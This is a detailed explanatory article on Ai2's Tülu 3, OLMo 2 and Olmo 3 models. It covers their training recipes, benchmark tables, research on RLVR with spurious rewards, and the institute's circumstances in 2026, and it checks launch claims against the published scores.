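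If β is 0.05 and the divergence is 4, the objective is 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. If a later model gets three of four answers right but its divergence is 60, the objective falls to 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, because the larger penalty outweighs the gain from more correct answers.

For math, the checker tests only the final answer, so a correct guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Ai2 tried adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward, but that mostly introduced noise.

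### Did Tülu 3 beat Llama?

"We did it," Lambert wrote in the launch post, meaning that Tülu 3 had surpassed Meta's Instruct models at 8B and 70B. These are the development scores in the paper's main comparison:

| Test | Llama 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 71.2 | 68.2 | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 20.2 | 29.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
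| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.1 | 55.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 71.9 | 69.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.5 | 62.6 | 77.0 | 74.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.5 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 83.4 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 86.3 | 83.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 82.9 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.6 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 83.2 |
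| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.2 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Safety (six tests) | 75.2 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 88.3 |
| Average | 62.9 | 65.1 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The averages support Lambert, but Tülu wins only seven of the twelve tests at 8B and six at 70B. (Another table in the paper has different BigBenchHard scores, which would give Tülu an eighth win at 8B.) Most of its lead in the averages comes from chat and safety. Without those two rows, Tülu is ahead by about half a point at 8B and behind by 0.3 at 70B. Lambert's old worry about GPT-4 as a judge also applies to the chat score, since Ai2 had trained the model on GPT-4o's preferences.

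Llama averages higher than Tülu on the seven tests that Ai2 had set aside, scoring 36.4 against 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 against 47.2 at 70B. Tülu leads only on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Part of the gap in mathematics arose because Tülu tended to write its answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which the program that read them handled poorly. Ai2 also couldn't tell whether Meta had used any of these tests while developing Llama.

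The claim therefore holds on average across the tests that guided Ai2's work, but it fails on the held-out tests. Still, a team a tenth the size of Meta's came close to Meta's results, and it published the figures that contradict the claim.

Ai2 released a checkpoint after every stage, so the average scores show where the improvement came from:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
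|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

The 405B averages cover ten tests instead of twelve. At the two smaller sizes, DPO improved results far more than RLVR, which later became famous. RLVR had a narrow effect. At 8B, it raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 and MATH from 42.0 to 43.7, after using training problems from those two datasets. The safety score fell after both DPO and RLVR, from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 85.5 at the end.

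### The 405B run

On 30 January 2025 Ai2 released a version of Tülu 3 built on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model. The run needed 256 GPUs, and this time the RLVR stage used only MATH problems. That stage raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, and scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped it after 75 steps for lack of computing power.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) presents this as a sign that RLVR helps larger models more. The smaller models trained on a mixture of tasks, though, so the comparison isn't like for like. DPO had also lowered the 405B model's MATH score from 63.4, so some of the gain only made up for that drop.

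The announcement's main claim was that the model surpassed DeepSeek V3, the Chinese company's flagship chat model. It scored 80.7 to V3's 75.9, but without the safety tests its lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.0. By then DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model whose central training stage was reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that reward nothing

Ai2 coined the term RLVR, which caught on, but the underlying idea was not Ai2's alone. The Tülu 3 paper cites earlier work that used checked answers to improve models' mathematics, and DeepSeek used a similar method for V3, whose paper came out about a month after Tülu 3. Ai2 later used the Tülu 3 recipe for OLMo 2 and a reasoning version of it for Olmo 3.

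Many academic groups tested RLVR on Alibaba's Qwen models, which improved readily. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), with Lambert among them, asked how much of that improvement depended on the reward being right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
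|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting only | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. They did not work on OLMo 2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the Llama model improved only when the reward was informative. The study therefore gives no reason to think that Tülu 3's small RLVR gains, which were on Llama models, were spurious.

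At first, Shao and colleagues could only explain why random rewards worked by saying that training must somehow bring out reasoning the model had learned in pretraining. They later traced the effect to GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel, but GRPO also ignores updates that would move that probability too far at once.

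Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Over many random pushes, the model drifts towards tokens that already have high probability.

Qwen2.5-Math already usually wrote its solutions as Python-like code, without running it, and its answers were more often right when written this way. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers in this style from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in this and other papers on similar grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat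 a better prompt.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contaminated data for unreliable results, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how RLVR could switch a model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But the second paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a question the model had learned to solve would also fit that description. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. It notes that none of its datasets appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, as evidence that the training problems were new to the model.

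Outsiders can't investigate Qwen any further than that. With OLMo 2, researchers can search the training text for the test questions and count how much of that text works through mathematics in code. They could also add more of this kind of text to the mixture, pretrain a small model on it, and see whether random rewards begin to work. OLMo's data lets researchers test the rival explanations, though it can't settle what Qwen memorised.

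Tülu 3's experiments had already shown how much the base model matters. After the same supervised fine-tuning, a model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.4 on MATH, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 and one built on Llama's 70B model scored 53.7.

### The recipes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, after leaving Ai2, Lambert reviewed the field with Finbarr Timbers, a colleague he had recruited there. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* groups Tülu 3 with Llama 3 as practical versions of the early ChatGPT-era recipe. R1 made reinforcement learning the main stage in 2025, and many leading recipes of 2026 split it among specialists. The new method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, works like this:

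1. The developer trains a separate teacher for each field, such as mathematics, coding or web search, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the fields.
3. The training program sends each answer to the teacher for that field and adjusts the student, token by token, towards the probabilities the teacher would have given.

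Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used it with more than ten teachers. Lambert gives two main reasons for the change. Training one model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks together eventually improves some skills while weakening others, and a large company can give each teacher to a different team. Some developers still don't use it. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, combines three specialists through supervised fine-tuning.

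DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes. Lambert hypothesizes that it mainly corrects small flaws left by training on other models' answers, such as the Qwen and DeepSeek answers used to train Olmo 3. A company that generates data from its own models would have fewer of these flaws to correct. Timbers thinks fashion is also part of the reason. Lambert still expects DPO to help teams that are starting from scratch.

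Lambert thinks the three stages of Tülu 3 came closer to the leading labs' results than the same stages can for a reasoning model. He thinks an organisation's structure largely determines how complicated its recipe can become, so catching up would take more people as well as more computing power.

The new method also has trouble combining teachers with very different training, according to NVIDIA, which reported that it ran into this problem because it had developed the teachers and student in parallel. Lambert wants the company to release some of the teachers, along with the student as it was before distillation, so that other researchers could study the problem without first training a dozen specialists.

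## OLMo 2 and Olmo 3: can fully open models keep up?

Tülu 3 still depended on Meta for its base models. Ai2 released OLMo 2, a fully open base for the Tülu 3 recipe, in the same month, November 2024. The first versions had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter version followed in March 2025.

Ai2 trained each model in two stages. The first used about 4 trillion tokens for the 7B model, 5 trillion for the 13B and 6 trillion for the 32B, mostly from web pages. The second, called mid-training, was much shorter and concentrated on better web pages, academic papers and synthetic math problems. Ai2 ran it several times on different samples or orderings of the data, then averaged the weights of the resulting models. In total, the three models were trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025).

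### The failed 70B run

Ai2 had also tried and failed to train a 70B model early in 2024. Dirk Groeneveld, who leads OLMo's pretraining, told Interconnects that the model stalled at around 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, jumped and recovered more and more often. The gradient norm, the size of the adjustment computed from each batch of text, rose slowly, and whenever it reached 0.4 the run failed. Changing the learning rate or the batch size only delayed the failure.

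Experiments at 70B cost too much, but the 7B model had both symptoms even though it trained to the end. The team could try a fix on it and know within about 12 hours whether the numbers had improved. For comparison, they used Amber, an LLM360 model that had neither symptom. Because its makers had published the data and setup, Ai2 could look for the differences that mattered.

The biggest change was to the random weights a model starts from. Ai2 had borrowed a scheme that makes these weights smaller in later layers. It had looked better in tests of 100 to 200 billion tokens, but at 7B the trouble only shows after about 2 trillion. OLMo 2 instead draws every starting weight from one distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. In a test that Walsh and colleagues designed to go wrong quickly, the new scheme cut the share of gradient readings that counted as spikes from 0.40%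 to 0.03%. They also removed documents in which a short string of tokens repeats 32 times or more, because the batches that set off spikes often contained such text. Extra normalisation steps keep the numbers inside the model from growing too large.

OLMo 2's post-training followed the Tülu 3 recipe. The last stage, RLVR, had added only 0.4 points to Tülu 3 8B's average, but it added more than 4 points to OLMo 2 13B, according to Lambert in Interconnects' *OLMo 2 and building effective teams for training language models*. Ai2 had about half of that gain the night before the release and got the rest by letting more runs with different random seeds continue. Lambert concluded that reinforcement learning needs several seeds. The 4 points therefore probably come from the best of several runs, and a single run would usually gain less.

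### A third of the compute

Lambert still wanted to judge open models by their performance relative to their training compute. He accepted that users care about other things, but said Ai2 used this measure to secure more resources for longer training runs. In its March 2025 announcement, *OLMo 2 32B*, Ai2 said the model performed about as well as Qwen 2.5 32B and cost a third as much to train.

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OLMo 2 and Qwen both have about 32 billion parameters, but OLMo 2 trained on 6 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion, so OLMo 2 used about one third as much compute. Including mid-training, OLMo 2 used about 13 × 10²³ operations, or 37% of Qwen's 35 × 10²³.

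The 18 trillion figure is uncertain because Alibaba gives it as a maximum for the Qwen 2.5 models and has declined to disclose the count for each size. If the 32B model was trained on fewer tokens, Ai2 saved less compute. (One table in the OLMo 2 paper lists Qwen 2.5 32B at only 16 × 10²³, but that is also the figure for the 14B model and looks like a copying error.) The base models' average scores on Ai2's tests, 73.3 and 74.9, support the claim of similar performance.

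### "GPT-4 class"

In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, Lambert went further than the announcement and called OLMo 2 32B a fully open "GPT-4 class model", meaning OpenAI's original GPT-4 of 2023. Ai2 had not compared the two models, but Lambert thought the claim was "fair game" because OLMo 2 32B beat the latest GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

The table gives the main scores of the post-trained models. The column without DROP, a reading test, is recalculated from the published results.

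| Model | Pretraining compute (10²³ operations) | Average of ten tests | Average without DROP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 13 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 49.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | 60.5 | 59.4 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Unknown | 65.7 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Up to 35 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

OLMo 2 clearly beats GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its lead over GPT-4o mini depends on the DROP benchmark, where GPT-4o mini scored 36.3 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.2. Ai2 acknowledged in the announcement that formatting problems had sharply lowered scores on tests such as DROP for both GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Without DROP, OLMo 2 falls behind both models. The evidence supports the claim that a fully open model has beaten GPT-3.5, a real milestone, but doesn't establish that one has matched GPT-4.

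Google had released Gemma 3, an open-weight model, the day before. Lambert himself pointed out that the two base models were very close (74.7 for Gemma, 73.3 for OLMo) and that Gemma was "way better after post-training". The post-trained models' averages differ by only 2.5 points, but Gemma leads by over 20 points in chat and 26 in competition mathematics.

### Eighteen months behind

In the same post Lambert estimated that fully open models were about 18 months behind the closed labs, and that this gap had stayed fairly constant. He didn't show how he got this figure. His "GPT-4 class" claim would imply a longer lag, since OpenAI had released the original GPT-4 almost exactly two years earlier.

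Lambert attributed the gap more to resources than to method. A developer can improve a model by making it bigger, or by finding better data and techniques at the same size. Fully open projects were mostly limited to the second, and DeepSeek reportedly had at least ten times as much computing power as Ai2. Open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached the frontier when companies scaled them up, and he saw little reason why OLMo would not do the same.

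Gemma 3 doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Google used less than twice OLMo's pretraining compute, and the gap opened in post-training, where skill and staff matter a lot. But Gemma also learned from a larger teacher model during pretraining, and having access to such a model is also a resource.

Since then, other fully open developers have obtained more computing power. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin finished pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on 5 November 2026. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the same as the maximum for Qwen 2.5. By the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, its training took about twice as much compute as OLMo 2 32B's.

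In a newer estimate from Marin, Feuer places its smaller Snowball model, post-trained entirely in the open, 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This is not directly comparable with Lambert's 18 months, because he was measuring against closed laboratories, which are usually ahead of the open-weight developers too.

Lambert's argument also changed in the March post. He had written many articles on definitions in 2024 and now dismissed much of that debate as "bickering". He thought community norms would largely decide what counted as open, and that for now the norm was Llama's weights. He considered "why open" the more important question, and his answers included privacy, transparency and the freedom to adapt a model. This made performance matter more to his case. A company with sensitive data might well run a small model on its own machines, but it is unlikely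 to choose a weak one just because the training text is public.

### Olmo 3 and the model flow

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, again at 7B and 32B. It trained the larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training and a short stage on long documents, which let the model handle up to 65,000 tokens at once. Ai2's *Olmo 3* uses the term "model flow" for everything the institute published: every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make and change the model. Anyone can start again from a point along the way, and Ai2 itself took three branches from the base model:

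- *Think* writes out long reasoning before it answers.
- *Instruct* gives short, direct answers and can call outside software tools.
- *RL Zero* skips the other post-training stages and applies reinforcement learning straight to the 7B base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, following instructions and a general mixture.

RL Zero is for researchers who want to know what reinforcement learning adds. Ai2 removed overlaps between RL Zero's training problems and the earlier training data so that recalled answers would not inflate the results, as they may have with Qwen. The base model's mid-training had already included reasoning traces, but those are public too.

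*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Google engineers used the model flow to train Olmo 3 7B again from scratch, with different software and on Google's own chips. Their model matched the original on held-out measures after both pretraining and mid-training. Ai2's team co-wrote the paper, so this was not a wholly independent check, but nobody could attempt it with Qwen or Gemma.

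For Think and Instruct, Ai2 kept the three stages of Tülu 3. In the DPO preference data for Think, the preferred answer in each pair came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Lambert's intuition is that the model learns from the difference between the answers, not only from the quality of the better one. The two Qwen models differ very consistently, and the gains were larger than Ai2 expected, even on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

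During reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer it generates is right or every answer is wrong. Ai2's software therefore kept generating answers until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results. After the launch, Ai2 continued the 32B run for 21 more days on 224 chips and released the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think.

### The best 32B base model?

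Lambert's release post opens by calling Olmo 3 "the best 32B base model". A few paragraphs later he puts it "in the same ballpark as Qwen 2.5" and ahead of Marin and Gemma 3. These are the scores for the main groups of tests from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*:

| Tests | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 61.9 | 49.3 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
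| Code | 39.7 | 30.8 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 74.5 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Multiple choice, other | 85.6 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 89.3 |
| Generative question answering | 79.8 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 68.5 |

Both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 beat Olmo 3 in four of the five groups. Olmo 3's lead in the fifth is doubtful, because Qwen scored only 40.4 on CoQA, one of the tests in that group, but 96.8 on a multiple-choice version of the same test. The low score looks like a problem with answer format more than with reading. Qwen also led on all four tests that Ai2 had held back until the release.

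"Same ballpark" is fair, though generous for code. "Best" is true only among fully open models of this size, a qualification included in the technical report. Lambert's better argument for the model's importance was that researchers had few recent base models of this size to choose from, with the base version of Qwen3 32B still unreleased.

The reasoning model did better. Olmo 3.1 Think averages 75.9 over the sixteen tests in the report's summary, compared with 75.1 for Qwen3 32B. But Qwen scores higher on nine of them, and Olmo's lead comes from IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where it scored 68.1 to Qwen's 37.3. Qwen is clearly ahead on difficult science questions and on one of the main coding tests.

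Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the original 32B Think model at $2.75 million. That covers 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour, including 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. The extra run for Olmo 3.1 would add about $226,000 at the same rate. The $2.75 million excludes salaries and the research behind the recipe, which Ai2 had developed on models of 7B or smaller.

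Ai2 also stresses that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. This comparison overstates Olmo's efficiency, since Olmo trained on Qwen's answers and so picked up some of what Qwen had learned from its larger training set. Lambert says Ai2 distilled both Think and Instruct from leading open and closed models. Olmo 3 still counts as fully open because Ai2 published the text it trained on. But a researcher who traces a behavior in Olmo to one of Qwen's answers can't trace it further, because Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training data. Lambert had conceded in March that projects like Ai2's would struggle without Llama and DeepSeek.

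### American models

The Olmo 3 post is subtitled "America's truly open reasoning models", and Lambert claimed that Olmo 3 included the best "Western" 7B models for thinking and for chat. He wrote that the 7B recipe "competes with Qwen 3", but the qualifier "Western" was necessary because the 8B Qwen base model beat Olmo's by 12 points in math and 15 in code. He also named NVIDIA's 9B Nemotron model as a very strong Western rival.

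Lambert's case for American models is partly commercial. In March 2025 he observed that corporate IT departments worry about the best open models being Chinese, "whether or not it is a reasonable worry". If they won't install Qwen, they need another model. Lambert also runs the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign for which he called Olmo 3 "one small step" towards what he would consider success.

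He was uneasy about this way of arguing. In the release post, he wrote that scientists don't like to judge their work by where it comes from, but that many businesses consider origin when they handle sensitive data. The national label fits Olmo 3 poorly, because the model he promoted as an American alternative had learned from Chinese ones. By the time he left Ai2 in June 2026, he was thinking more about research than about products. He expected China to become the global home of AI research within a few years, which he defined in Interconnects as the place where ideas are accessible and spread rapidly. On that view, the United States falls behind whenever its researchers stop publishing, regardless of which country's models businesses use.

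### Ai2 in 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, for its Superintelligence team. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text, joined too. The number of hires from Ai2 later reached at least ten, including the core of the OLMo team, according to *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (Bishop, 2026).

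Money was part of the reason. Ai2 now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen, Ai2's late founder, left instructions for. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the fund was replacing its general annual grant with support for individual proposals. They expected it to favour practical applications over open foundation models. The fund's spokesperson said only that its strategies were still under development, and all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 had full funding. But Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, had already questioned whether a non-profit should spend donations trying to keep pace with the largest companies.

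Lambert wrote in his farewell that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3. He judged that fully open post-training recipes were as far behind as ever, based on what other laboratories had released, especially their work on agents and on-policy distillation. He gave no new estimate of how many months behind the recipes were.

Ai2 says its work continues. In March its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said a "broad, experienced team" would carry on the projects that the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA support. On 30 November Ai2 said its commitment to accessible research was unchanged and began a week of four releases, which ended with a new Molmo. It has also brought a new computing cluster online, and it reports that Olmo researchers are asking scientists what they would need from its next models, which would suit a funder interested in applications.

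The two autumn releases closest to Olmo were a training framework and a set of small models. Olmo-core 3, released on 1 October, is software for training mixture-of-experts models of up to about a trillion parameters (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*), though Ai2 has not shown a model of that size.

Olmicro, the first of the week's releases, came out on 30 November and consists of five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia for researchers with modest hardware. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight chips. The largest averages 56.5 on the tests Ai2 introduced with Olmo 3, close to the 56.7 of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also released 1,707 checkpoints. A trend line through the four smaller models predicts the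 largest one's score to within 0.3 points, which gives researchers some reason to expect results on the small models to carry over.

Olmicro is the kind of research infrastructure Lambert had always wanted OLMo to be, but it doesn't replace Olmo 3. The largest Olmicro used about a thirteenth as much computing as Olmo 3 32B. As of early December 2026, Ai2 had apparently not released another Olmo trained from scratch with 32 billion or more parameters since Olmo 3. But it seems to be preparing a successor, since Wiggers calls Olmo-core 3 one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo".
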